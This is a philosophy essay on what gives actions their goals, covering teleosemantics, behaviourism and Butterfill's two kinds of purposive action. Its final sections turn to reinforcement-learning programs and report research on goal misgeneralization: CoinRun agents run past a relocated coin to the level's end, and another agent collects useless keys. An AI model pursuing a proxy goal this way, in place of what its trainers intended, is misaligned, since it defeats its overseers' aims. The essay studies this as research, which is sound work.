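Millikan also warns against translating the frog's state into an English sentence. "There's a fly here now" belongs to a language in which we can also say that there isn't a fly, that there's a pellet instead, or that there was a fish on Tuesday. The frog's state has no such contrasts and can vary only in when and where it occurs. Some of the apparent choice between "fly" and "food" may come from our language rather than from the frog.

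Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, suggests we could accept that a state sometimes has several contents at once, though not just any contents. Bergman thinks we should judge a theory by whether it gives representations standards they can fail to meet, makes sense of what the animal does and explains how its states carry information. If both "fly" and "food" pass these tests, there may be no further fact about which the frog represents. That seems acceptable for a frog, but it would be harder to accept that there is no fact about whether Ashwin wanted Sarah to feel better or only to smile, because he could tell the difference and might act on it.

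Papineau agrees that desires would help to settle what a frog's states represent. If a frog wanted flying insects as such, the state that guided its tongue would represent insects. But frogs don't seem to have a single decision-making system that uses beliefs to satisfy desires. Damage to different parts of a frog's visual system can separately affect how it catches prey, avoids obstacles and jumps away from looming threats.

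Paul Pietroski imagined a case in which an animal seems to want one thing, but its evolutionary history suggests it wants another. The kimu are simple creatures that live in a valley where predators called snorf hunt them at dawn. A mutation allows some kimu to detect red, which they enjoy seeing, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. The kimu seem to climb the hill to see something red. On Millikan's theory, though, the state that red things produce in them represents the absence of snorf, because that is what made climbing useful.

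Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would happily walk over to it. Millikan accepts the odd consequence and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. Papineau replies that Pietroski's description suggests more than the story contains. If the kimu used their vision for many purposes, such as finding apples, their state might well represent red. If it only ever gets them away from predators, he finds it less strange to say it represents safety.

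Papineau's reply is reasonable as an account of what the kimu's state *represents*, but less convincing as an account of what they are trying to do. A kimu that reached the flag would have what it enjoys, and would have no reason to feel that its plan had gone wrong, even if a snorf was about to eat it. It is natural to say that the kimu climb to see red, though the biological function of climbing is to avoid snorf. A defender of the past-success view could say this too if earlier enjoyment of red things made each kimu keep climbing. Its own learning would then give it a different goal from the one its ancestors' survival suggests.

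### Are there two kinds of purposive action?

Butterfill thinks mentalists are right about actions people take because they see a reason to, and teleologists are right about unreflective actions, such as running for the last bus. In one of his examples, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for but doesn't at first know why it should help. Once she works this out, she keeps kissing him, now partly because it makes sense to her.

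Butterfill argues that purposive action doesn't require thought about reasons, using a simplified version of an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learned to press a lever for sugar solution, and the experimenters then made it ill so that it became averse to the solution. They kept it away from the solution until it was back at the lever. At first it pressed as vigorously as a rat that still liked the solution. When some solution arrived, the rat wouldn't go near it and stopped pressing. Butterfill argues that learned associations can't easily explain this, because they should have reduced the pressing from the start. His explanation is that the rat still wanted the solution and hadn't yet discovered its aversion.

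Thorndike would also have predicted the result in this simplified form, since the rat pressed until a press brought something nasty. The outcome devaluation tests in which presses delivered no food are better evidence for Butterfill's conclusion.

Butterfill argues that mentalists who think there is only one kind of purposive action can't accept that the rat acts purposively while denying that this requires it to think about reasons. He describes Richard, who favours a wealthy subordinate because he wants her to think well of him. Richard's belief that she is wealthy drives him to favour her, but he also believes that wealthy people are never impressed by favouritism, so her wealth isn't a *reason* for what he does. Butterfill concludes that what someone believes can't become their reason unless they see how it supports the action.

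The mentalist could require less than that, perhaps only that the agent believe the action will bring about the result. Richard doesn't believe this about favouritism, but a rat that passes a devaluation test may, as Heyes and Dickinson thought, believe that pressing brings sugar, without thinking of this as a reason. Butterfill objects that every unreflective action would then have the same reason, "because it works", though that consequence seems acceptable for a rat.

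Butterfill's argument against the teleologist uses a different example. Tom is driving Ayesha and wants to impress her, so he overtakes recklessly, even though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. This is irrational. He has no false belief about what she likes, so he isn't simply mistaken, and he is trying to impress her, so he isn't acting on blind impulse. Butterfill says that a teleologist can't explain this. On the teleologist's account, Tom's reasons are the conditions under which his action normally succeeds, and these always count in favour of the action. The overtaking is irrational because it won't impress Ayesha, and that fact could never be one of those conditions.

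Millikan's account of how reasons explain actions, in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, suggests an answer. She compares giving someone's reasons with explaining a machine by how it is supposed to work, which includes saying where it went wrong. For example, an outboard motor may stall because of dirt in the carburettor. She thinks that reasoning well could be one of the things human minds are for, even if people often do it badly. A teleologist could therefore say that Tom's desire led him to a kind of driving that has impressed other passengers, and that his belief about Ayesha should have stopped him but didn't. If he had wrongly thought that she admired recklessness, his reasoning could have worked properly with a false belief. If he had been in a frenzy, he might not have been choosing a way to impress her at all.

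Butterfill could reply that this judges the action by the wrong standard. If John shoots at a particular rabbit, the basic test of his shot is whether he hit that rabbit, not whether it was big enough for dinner. Likewise, Tom's action is irrational by Tom's own standards, whatever his mind evolved to do. Butterfill thinks that on the teleologist's account, an agent who is aware of reasons can only detect standards that something else has set.

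But a teleologist can give that awareness a more active function. If Ashwin learned that lilies reminded Sarah of a funeral, he would see a reason against them and might buy tulips instead. Part of the function of thinking about reasons is plausibly to change what people do in this way. Tom is also an odd example of how such thinking affects action, since it made what he did irrational without changing it.

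Whether there are two kinds of purposive action then depends partly on what we count. Butterfill counts kinds of explanation. Millikan treats intentional purposes as biological purposes that work through inner representations, so for her a person who weighs reasons does something that simpler animals also do, but in a more complicated way. She can accept that weighing reasons greatly changes what people do without accepting that it gives them a different kind of purpose.

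Butterfill and Millikan disagree more clearly about the conditioned blink. Even Butterfill's unreflective actions start from something the agent wants, and his teleological explanation of the rat includes the claim that the rat *intends* to get sugar solution. If the rat's press no longer depends on wanting the sugar, it belongs to neither of his kinds of action, and he would call it a mere response, whereas on Millikan's account it can still have a purpose.

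## Lost glasses, a robbery and world peace: goals never reached before

A man moving papers around on his desk says, "I am looking for my glasses." He has probably found them under papers before, so the past-success view can easily explain his search. But people also pursue things nobody has ever had, as when they march for world peace. If goals came only from past success, nobody could march in order to bring peace about.

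### What "I am looking for my glasses" means

The man at the desk is Skinner's example, from *Science and Human Behavior*. In a passage that Ramnerö and Törneke quote, Skinner says there is "no current goal, incentive, purpose or meaning to be taken into account". He thought the man's answer was an abbreviation, which could mean that his glasses are missing, that he will stop what he is doing once he finds them, or that he has found them before by behaving this way. Near the end of his life, Skinner (1989) still held that words like "intention" only seem to point to the future.

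The translation is right that past finds help explain why the man lifts papers and doesn't look in the oven. It is also right that his stopping point distinguishes looking for glasses from tidying the desk, even if his hands move the same way.

But neither is enough to make his glasses the goal. Someone who bought a first pair yesterday has never found lost glasses, but can still look for them. Someone eating crisps in front of the television may stop when the bag is empty, even though emptying it wasn't the goal. Finding the glasses has to end the search *because* the search was for them, and the translation was supposed to explain this.

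The philosopher Norman Malcolm objected that the man doesn't need to consult his past to know what he is looking for. Willard Day defended Skinner, saying that Malcolm had confused how to analyse what people say about their behaviour with how to test whether it is true. Foxall (2008), in *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, sides with Malcolm. Anyone could in principle check whether moving papers has led to glasses before, but the man knows what he is looking for without checking, so the statement that he is looking for his glasses can't be equivalent to the statement about his past.

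Malcolm and Foxall seem right about what the man means, but his history may still be part of what makes his statement true. People can know they have a toothache without knowing anything about nerves, even though the toothache may depend on a nerve. A defender of the past-success view can therefore give up Skinner's translation and still claim that the man's past success in finding things gives his search its goal.

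### The robbery, the march and the impossible construction

*Skinner skinned* (Dennett, 1978) gives an example that is harder for Skinner to explain. A robber threatens a man who has never been robbed before, and the man hands over his wallet, obviously to avoid getting hurt. Nothing has reinforced this behavior, because he has never done it before.

Ramnerö and Törneke imagine someone who joins a demonstration after hearing that it will contribute to world peace. Nothing has ever produced world peace, so neither this person nor anyone else has a history of achieving it.

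Some goals can't be reached at all. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this was impossible. Nissen (1983), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, argues that Wright's formula can't account for some behaviour directed at impossible goals. Under the formula, an action is for the sake of a result only if it tends to bring that result about, and nothing tends to bring about the impossible. We can still apply the formula to pressing a disconnected lever, because pressing it has generally worked, but Hobbes's constructions never worked.

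Nissen also denies that intentional human actions meet the formula's requirement that they occur because they tend to bring about their results. Hobbes's case makes this plausible, since he only had to *believe* that a construction would work to try it. Wright thought that we describe animals' goals by extending the way we talk about people. Nissen replies that if human actions don't meet the requirement, there is nothing to extend. This objection damages Wright's account of how we came to talk about animals' goals, but a rat's lever press could still be for food because of its history, even if human actions don't meet the requirement.

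The examples support a simple argument:

1. People sometimes act in order to bring about a result that no earlier action of that kind has brought about.
2. If past success is the only source of goals, an action can be for a result only if earlier actions of that kind brought it about.
3. Therefore, past success is not the only source of goals.

The conclusion contradicts Skinner, who thought all talk of purpose was really about past consequences. It is compatible with the weaker claim that past success *can* be enough for a goal, but anyone who makes only that claim still has to explain what gives the marcher a goal. If they answer that the marcher represents peace, critics will ask why a rat could have a goal without representing food.

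### Finding a similar success

One reply is to interpret "of that kind" more broadly. The man may never have met a robber, but perhaps he once gave his lunch money to a bully and got away unhurt. He has also obeyed police officers. Handing over the wallet resembles these actions, so he could be doing it because they kept him out of trouble.

But almost anything he did would have resembled something that had worked. If he had run, we could have mentioned a dog he once outran, and if he had shouted, a time when shouting brought help. Choosing the similarity after seeing what he did doesn't explain why he did that and not something else. Foxall similarly complains that behaviourists fill gaps in their explanations with plausible but imaginary learning histories that nobody can test, and points out that when they say reinforcement strengthens a whole class of responses, they are describing generalisation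 without explaining it.

This charge isn't always fair, because experimenters can sometimes measure similarity in advance. They can train a pigeon to peck a green disc, record how often it pecks discs of other colours, and use the results to predict what another pigeon will do. We can imagine a similar test for the robbery. If the robber made the same gestures in the same tone but spoke a language the man didn't know, the man might not realise that he should hand over his wallet. He would probably hand it over if the robber silently showed him a polite note with the same threat, even though the note would look and sound nothing like a school bully.

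So the similarity that lets us predict what he will do is in what he thinks people want and threaten to do. Past success can still explain why he gives in to threats, since he has avoided harm before. But the explanation now requires him to represent the situation, much as Dretske's rat had to represent the light. It doesn't yet require him to represent the result he is after.

The march is harder for this reply to explain. The marcher may have settled a few quarrels between friends, but marching isn't much like settling a quarrel. Earlier marches produced good company and a feeling of having done something. If these rewards are why the marcher keeps marching, the past-success view implies that the march is for company. Some people do march for company, but someone who would stay at home on learning that marches prolong wars, however good the company, seems to be after peace. *For a science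 of layered mechanisms* distinguishes the internal goals that regulate what people do from the functions their conduct has because of its past effects. A march could have both a goal and a function, and the two could be different.

### New behaviour from old parts

Behaviourists have also tried to explain new behaviour as a combination of things an animal or person has already learned to do. *Why Private Events Are Associative* (Epstein, 2009) describes a problem in which people have to tie together two strings that hang from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Many people tie an object to one string to extend their reach, which doesn't work. But when they put the object down, the string swings a little, and they solve the problem almost immediately by making a pendulum.

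In Epstein's account, each action changes what the person sees, which changes what they are likely to do next. A computer model that combines existing behaviours in this way has predicted reasonably well, moment by moment, what people will do in new situations. These predictions are a good answer to the charge that the similarity is chosen afterwards. However, the account explains how people find a new *means*. The experimenter had already given them the goal of tying the strings together.

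Dennett later distinguished "Skinnerian creatures", which blindly try different responses until one works, from "Popperian creatures", which try out responses internally before acting. The man in the robbery looks Popperian if he thinks of running, imagines the robber shooting him and reaches for his wallet instead. Epstein objects that Dennett merely assumes operant conditioning is too simple to explain this. A Skinnerian creature could try out a response silently, and the imagined consequences could reinforce or punish that response.

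That may well be how it works, but then something inside the man stands for a shooting that hasn't happened, and it affects what he does. It is still a representation even if we call it covert behaviour. Epstein's answer might save conditioning as a theory of how thinking works, but if it is right, so is much of what the representational view says about the man with the wallet.

### Following a rule

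Skinner himself thought people can learn from words what they haven't learned from experience. For him, a rule is a statement made beforehand that specifies a behaviour and its consequence. Ramnerö and Törneke give the example of a man who hears that he will find his glasses if he digs into a pot of mashed potatoes. He might do it even though digging in mashed potatoes has never produced glasses. They define goal-directed behaviour as behaviour under the influence of statements about goals, including statements people make silently to themselves.

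They think Skinner left open how a statement can have this influence, and take an answer from relational frame theory, a behaviourist theory of language. Children learn to relate things by what people say about them, as well as by how the things look. For example, a child can learn that a small coin is worth "more" than a large one. Once someone has learned to respond to such words, the words can change how that person responds to something new. Someone who enjoys Scotch and hears that Japanese whisky is better may go out of their way to get some, even if they have never tasted it. People can also relate things in time, as coming "later", or as cause and effect. Together these abilities let someone follow a rule such as "if you do this, you may get something better than what you have now".

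The theory also has an explanation for why people keep working toward a goal they haven't reached. Denis O'Hora and Kristen Maglieri noted that people perform better with harder goals, whether or not they reach them. If stating a goal only signaled that a reward was available, harder goals should make people perform worse, because they lead to the reward less often. O'Hora and Maglieri suggest that a goal gives people something to compare their progress with. If the goal is to finish ten tasks, finishing three brings them closer to it, and getting closer can itself be rewarding.

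World peace is a more difficult case, because it is hard to tell whether anyone is getting closer to it. Ramnerö and Törneke suggest that stating such a goal can change how rewarding other consequences are. A conversation with a stranger at a march might be more rewarding for someone who thinks of it as a step towards peace. They also expect people with such goals to find other rewards, mostly social ones, while pursuing them.

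The influence of a goal statement explains the marcher's behaviour much better than earlier marches that worked do. But for peace to be the goal, the statement has to guide the marcher through what it specifies. The words "world peace" might remind someone of a friend who will be at the march, and the person might go to see the friend. The statement would then have influenced the person's behaviour, but peace would not have been the goal.

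Words that specify a result and guide someone towards it represent that result in the sense that matters here. The goal they state can be fulfilled or unfulfilled, depending on whether the result comes about. When the marcher says the words silently, the representation is also internal. Ramnerö and Törneke reject talk of mental representations, but their theory looks more like an explanation of how people acquire some representations than an alternative to them. It relies on past success at an earlier stage, when other people reinforced the marcher for using and responding to words correctly.

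People can also follow false rules. Foxall reports experiments in which people did not adjust when the rewards changed. C. F. Lowe and colleagues thought these people were following cues they had produced themselves, which differed from person to person. For example, someone who silently says "I get a point every tenth press" may keep pressing according to that rule after it has stopped being true.

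Under Ramnerö and Törneke's definition, a rat's lever press would not be goal-directed even if it had earned the rat food a thousand times, because rats don't make or understand statements about goals. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the definition to defend the past-success view, since their account explains the march but leaves out the case that view was best at explaining.

### A goal as part of a pattern

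Other behaviourists deny that a goal is a separate cause of behaviour. William Baum regards the goal of an activity as part of the activity. On this view, walking to the city centre and walking to the beach are two different behaviours, not one behaviour with two goals. Rachlin also looks for the purpose of an act outside the person. According to a 1995 review of his *Behavior and Mind*, goals belong to behaviour over long periods and do not result from an inner process.

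This view accounts for world peace as a goal more easily than past success does. A march may be part of a year of campaigning, which may be part of a life that also includes writing to politicians and refusing to work for an arms company. Someone could see that the whole pattern was directed at peace even if it had never produced peace.

But the walks to the beach and to the city centre may start along the same route. If a car knocks the walker down before the routes split, there was still a fact about where they were going. Rachlin can look at a longer stretch of behaviour, such as whether the walker packed a towel. That will often be enough to tell where they were going, although someone could set off for the beach on impulse, without packing anything.

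The philosopher Robert Kane raises a related problem about the first act of a new pattern. A man who drinks four beers every night notices his stomach and decides to cut down to two. That evening he has two beers and is tempted by a third, but goes home. Rachlin explains self-control as the continuation of a pattern, but so far the only pattern is four beers a night, and the man has just broken it. Kane concludes that the new pattern must exist as a plan in the man's head before it exists in his behaviour. Foxall agrees that Rachlin can't explain the change without something like a decision.

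Rachlin could say that what the man does later determines what he was doing on the first evening. If he drinks two beers a night for the next year, going home early was the beginning of moderation. But if he dies in his sleep that night, there is no later pattern, and it still seems true that he went home in order to drink less. The robbery raises a similar problem, because it may be the only time in the man's life that anyone threatens him.

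The pattern view avoids inner representations, but it isn't really a defence of the past-success view, because it doesn't require earlier behaviour of the same kind to have succeeded. It is closer to the feedback theorists' idea that a system has a goal because of how it behaves, and it has similar trouble with a single act that fits several goals.

### New functions within a lifetime

Some defenders of historical accounts accept that goals like peace require representations, and try to explain those representations by past selection. Critics have long objected that past selection can't explain representations of things that didn't exist while humans were evolving. Roloff gives the example of "democracy" in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*.

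In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau (2019) answer that selection also happens inside a brain. They imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Eating red things brings food, so the brain keeps the first connection and loses the second. Garson and Papineau say the first connection has now gained the function of causing the rat to eat. On the usual version of their theory, activity in that connection represents something edible, whereas Neander would say it represents something red.

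A connection in the brain doesn't have offspring, so this account can't require reproduction. Justine Kingsbury objected that too many things would then have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but being hard isn't their function. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks don't compete, since how fast one wears away doesn't affect the others, whereas connections in the brain do affect one another's chances of survival. Limiting functions to things that compete in this way seems reasonable.

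Garson and Papineau's account also allows for goals that do the animal no good. The brain normally releases dopamine when a reward is better than expected, and this seems to strengthen the connections that led to the reward. Alcohol and cocaine trigger dopamine release directly. Garson and Papineau think it natural to say that the resulting behaviour has the function of getting the drug, although natural selection never favoured it for doing so.

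However, the rat's brain kept the connection because the rat had already eaten red things, and people become addicted to a drug after taking it. These goals are new to the species but not to the individual, while the marcher's goal is new to both. Selection among responses that have already succeeded therefore can't explain the marcher's goal.

For more complicated thoughts, Garson and Papineau borrow an idea from Millikan about how people acquire concepts. Suppose someone thinks cotton candy and fibreglass insulation are the same stuff. After tasting both, they conclude that the stuff is sweet and that it isn't. This contradiction may lead them to drop the concept or split it in two. A concept can therefore survive because it consistently tracks one thing, even if it has never helped anyone get that thing.

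Garson and Papineau offer this only as a sketch, but it could be extended to world peace. A marcher who has concepts of countries and wars, and who understands "no", can combine them into the thought of no country being at war. This thought doesn't need a history of its own, because each of its parts has one. In the same way, Hobbes could have formed the idea of a square with the same area as a given circle, although he could never have constructed one with ruler and compass.

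A thought of peace could be a goal or just a pleasant daydream. According to Millikan, it is a goal because the systems that form and use desires have succeeded often enough in the past, even if this particular desire is never fulfilled. On this account, past success matters only because it helps to explain what the marcher represents and what that representation is for. So the account can't help someone who wants to explain the march without any representation of peace.

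### Whether "he represents the goal" explains anything

Ramnerö and Törneke object that the future has no features for a goal to represent. They also ask how anyone could judge a goal realistic or unrealistic if there is nothing in the world to compare it with. But we can judge this from present facts. A plan to walk 200 kilometres by tomorrow evening is unrealistic because of how fast people walk.

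Representations of things that don't exist are common. An architect's plan may show a house that nobody ever builds, and a child can be afraid of a monster under the bed. *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) explains why this has seemed puzzling. A thing that doesn't exist can't cause anything, but representations of it seem to have effects. The representation itself does exist, which resolves at least part of the puzzle. When builders dig foundations, they do so because of the plan rather than the future house.

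This doesn't explain what makes the plan a plan of *that* house. A house that never exists can't have affected the plan, so something else must connect them. If the connection comes from the architect's intentions, we still need to know what makes those intentions about the house. Anyone who uses representations to explain goals has to explain this too, and the explanation may involve past success.

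Another complaint is that the explanation is empty. In a play by Molière, a student doctor says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to put people to sleep. Similarly, saying that a woman is marching because she represents peace as her goal adds nothing if the only evidence for the representation is that she is marching. Foxall, who thinks psychologists need words like "believes" and "desires", also warns that people can easily keep inventing such explanations in a circular way to fit whatever they observe.

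Even a real thought that comes before an action may not explain it. Foxall describes someone who thinks of a bacon sandwich and then goes to the fridge. The person was also thinking about many other things, and a habit of making sandwiches may have been the main cause. We would have better evidence that the thought guided the action if the person turned back after remembering on the way that a flatmate had finished the bacon.

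The marcher's representation isn't empty if it lets us predict something besides the march. If she wants peace, she should lose interest in marching once she becomes convinced it makes war more likely, and she might try writing to her government instead. If she wants company, she should go wherever her friends go next. The devaluation experiments gave the same kind of evidence about rats.

Explanations by past success can be just as empty. "She is marching because similar behaviour was reinforced" explains nothing if nobody knows what the behaviour was or how it was similar. A record of what she had done before and what came of it would help, but even a complete record would leave a gap in time between those events and today's march. *Are Foxall's Intentions Good?* (2007) defends behaviourists' willingness to leave such gaps open for the time being. That may be good enough for predicting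 what a rat in a box will do. For the marcher, most of the disagreement is about this gap, because whatever her past has left in her has to direct her towards something that isn't in her past.

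## A program trained by reward to reach a coin

Programs that learn from reward make a good test case for the two main answers, if such programs can have goals at all. Nobody has a full record of the marcher's past or a way to see how it has changed her, but researchers can get both for a program. They can store every game it plays and every reward it gets, change one thing in its training and start again, and read or alter any number inside it while it plays.

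### How reward changes a program

In the video game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, used here to turn the picture on the screen into a probability for each possible move. The networks received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no reward for anything else.

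The learning method adjusts the network's numbers to make moves that turned out better than expected more probable in similar pictures, and moves that turned out worse less probable. The reward is just a number used in this adjustment. After training, engineers can stop adjusting the numbers, and the network will play the same way whether or not it receives more rewards.

The coin comes at the end of a long run, so the method has to pass credit back to earlier moves. Butlin explains how this works in Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each move. After each move, the program works out an error:

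*error = reward + γ × (estimate for the best next move) − (estimate for the move just made)*

Here γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose three steps lead to a coin worth 10, all the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. On the first trip, only the last step's estimate changes, rising to 5. On the second trip, the middle step leads to a step with an estimate of 5, so its error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and its estimate rises to 2.25. On the third trip, the first step's estimate rises to about 1. The first two steps never earned a reward themselves, but the program now rates them more highly because each led to a step with a higher estimate.

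The CoinRun programs used a related method with two parts. The policy chooses the moves. The value estimate predicts how much reward is still to come, and training uses this prediction to measure whether a move turned out better than expected.

### Butlin on which programs have goals

On Dretske's account, a learned link between an inner indicator and an output is enough for agency. Butlin objects that this would make AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, an agent. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the program guesses a label, receives the correct one and adjusts its numbers to make that label more probable next time. Some pattern inside it came to produce the answer "panda" because the pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, as Dretske requires, but AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

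A program that learns from reward receives only a number, never the correct answer. Its moves also affect what it faces next, whereas AlexNet's guess about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. To do well, a game-playing program may have to make a move that earns nothing to reach a place where it can earn a lot. On Butlin's view, something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to "instrumental value". A process is sensitive in this way if it is influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs, and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

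This is a form of the past-success view, and it offers an answer to the worry that a purpose might belong to a habit-forming process rather than to the agent. Butlin thinks that feedback can give part of a system a function, as natural selection gave hearts theirs, but that a goal belongs to the whole system, because the whole system interacts with its surroundings over time. That explains why the goal wouldn't belong to a part, but it is less clear that it shows the whole system has a goal and not just a function.

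Planning isn't necessary on this view. Butlin counts programs as agents whether they choose moves by looking ahead with a learned model of the game or rely on their training without looking ahead. He even includes programs that only average the reward that followed each move, without representing the situation the move led to. But a program that works out the best route from a map its programmer supplied is not an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. A program that has stopped learning still counts, because its moves result from what it learned earlier.

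Engineers could record a reward-trained program's moves and use supervised learning to train a second program to copy them. The two programs may play identically, but Butlin says only the original is an agent, because the second program's training didn't depend on what the moves led to. He also accepts that Swampman, an imaginary accidental duplicate of a man, would not be an agent at first. The second program is harder to dismiss than Swampman, because engineers can actually make one.

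Butlin also says that a program is generally not an agent if it only learns which of several slot machines pays best, since its choices don't change the situation it faces. A rat in a Skinner box that relied only on a stored value for pressing would be much like that program. Real rats have to walk to the lever, press it and go to the tray, so they probably qualify as agents. But it's hard to see why the walk to the tray should affect whether the press is for food.

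He says he isn't trying to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed in the laboratory sense. In a 2023 paper, "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency", he made a stronger claim about programs that use a learned model. As Dung describes it in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the paper argued that these programs act for reasons because they represent and act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control in the laboratory sense. He thinks acting for reasons requires beliefs that the system can combine flexibly, and perhaps the ability to reflect on them as reasons. Dung seems right about reasons in this demanding sense, but a program could lack them and still have a goal.

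Dung rates systems separately on goal-directedness, autonomy, power to affect the world without help, planning and acting for reasons, rather than drawing a single line between agents and other systems. A system has goals in his minimal sense if its behaviour contains a real pattern that we can predict or explain better by attributing goals to it. If the original program has goals in this sense, so does the copy, which seems a better result than Butlin's. But this standard is easy to meet. Dung thinks a sufficiently complex language model trained to predict text has the goal of predicting it accurately, while Butlin denies that such a model is an agent, because its outputs didn't affect its later inputs in training.

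Others disagree about whether an agent has to consider the results of its actions. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of possible actions as the essential property of agency. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that programs that only look up a response to each situation can have a kind of intention, like that of people who act quickly and without deliberation. In an online discussion, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, one contributor points out that some very strong game-playing programs have no model to search with and still seem goal-directed, and suggests a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-directedness. Even if we agree that a program has a goal, we still need to know which one.

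### The coin that moved

In the training levels, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and the programs learned to get there reliably. When the researchers tested them on levels with the coin in a random place, the programs generally ignored it and ran on to the right-hand end, still dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a program keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

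*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result with newly trained programs. In another repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, while a program that moved right and jumped at random got it 55.50 per cent of the time by bumping into it. The trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference. Langosco and colleagues also found that their programs got the coin slightly more often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may have attracted them a little.

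Whenever the program reached the coin in training, it also reached the right-hand end. A defender of the past-success view could say that the running was for the coin, because the end brought a reward only when the coin was there. Millikan uses the same reasoning to decide what a frog is snapping at. On this view, a program that runs past the coin has failed to reach its goal. But the coin's position has almost no effect on what the program does, and that won't change because the program has stopped learning.

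The defender could instead say that training strengthened moving right, so the running is for getting to the right, and the coin only explains why training strengthened that movement. This fits the behaviour better, but it again implies that a rat's habitual press is for moving the lever and not for food.

The outcome changes if the two results don't always occur together during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, programs became much better at going to it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that it was enough to vary the coin's position over the rightmost fifth of the level. So what a program ends up pursuing depends on which results its past rewards distinguished, as we would expect on the past-success view.

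A maze experiment is harder to explain on that view. Langosco and colleagues rewarded programs for reaching a piece of cheese in the top right corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always brought a reward. Reaching the cheese now explained the programs' past successes better than reaching the corner did, but the programs went on relying on location until the region was quite large. Programs trained with the cheese always in the corner went straight there even when it was visible somewhere else. A defender could say that they were looking for cheese in the usual place, as people look for their keys in the usual drawer, but someone looking for keys will pick them up if they are visible on the table.

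In another maze, the reward was a yellow line, and the programs later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in their history of rewards favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from something about how these networks learn.

What went on inside the coin program matters for the representational view. Langosco and colleagues measured its value estimate on 950 pictures from different parts of the levels. The estimate was much higher near the right-hand end, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy took the program through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value estimate therefore favoured the wall, while the policy favoured going right, and neither favoured the coin.

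Like a rat's stored value for pressing, the value estimate represents how much reward is coming. But it doesn't choose the moves in the finished program, so it can't be the inner state that guides the running. The policy might contain a representation of the right-hand end, or it might just be a set of responses, such as moving right and jumping over things. In the second case, the representational view implies that the program wasn't running in order to reach anything, no matter how much reward it got in training.

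Langosco and colleagues judge whether a program has a goal by its behaviour. They compare how probable its path would be if it were pursuing one of a range of possible results with how probable the path would be under one of a range of fixed policies. In a simple grid, the method gave a probability of over 0.999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a program pursuing a result. The probability was about 0.07 for a path from a program that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks more directly, by also scoring programs on the mistaken goal, which never counted in training. Programs that did badly at the real goal tended to do well at the mistaken one.

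These tests are good at distinguishing a program with the wrong goal from one that has failed to learn. But the comparison depends on which possible goals and policies the researcher includes, and Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful list is hard to draw up. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. Like the feedback theorists' accounts, the tests identify a goal from the pattern of behaviour, so they can't show whether the program represents it.

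A game with keys and chests comes closer to outcome devaluation. A program got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the numbers, half the keys were useless, but the program still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It kept working for something that had lost its value, as a rat with a strong habit does.

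### What a reward function represents

Computer scientists often describe a program's reward function, the rule that assigns its rewards, as its goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) suggest treating a reward function as a sentence, with a form and a meaning. The form is a set of numbers, and the meaning is a preference ranking of policies, or possible ways of behaving. If a coin is the only source of reward, making it worth 20 instead of 10 changes the numbers but not the ranking, so the two reward functions mean the same thing. In their everyday example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same, but the second is easier to plan from.

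On the training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end would rank policies in practically the same way, so they have the same meaning there. Their meanings differ if we include levels where the coin is somewhere other than the end. Which goal the program was trained to pursue therefore depends partly on whether we count levels it never played.

Abel and Ho classify ways of specifying goals by what each can express and what calculations it makes easy. The simplest kind of reward depends only on the present situation, which makes it convenient to compute with, but it can't express every goal. For example, suppose we want a driver to keep to the same side on two successive roads, with no preference for left or right. "Left, left" beats "left, right" only if driving on the left earns more on the second road, but "right, right" beats "right, left" only if driving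 on the right earns more there. No reward of this kind can meet both conditions. Other ways of specifying goals, such as logics that describe the order of events, can express more.

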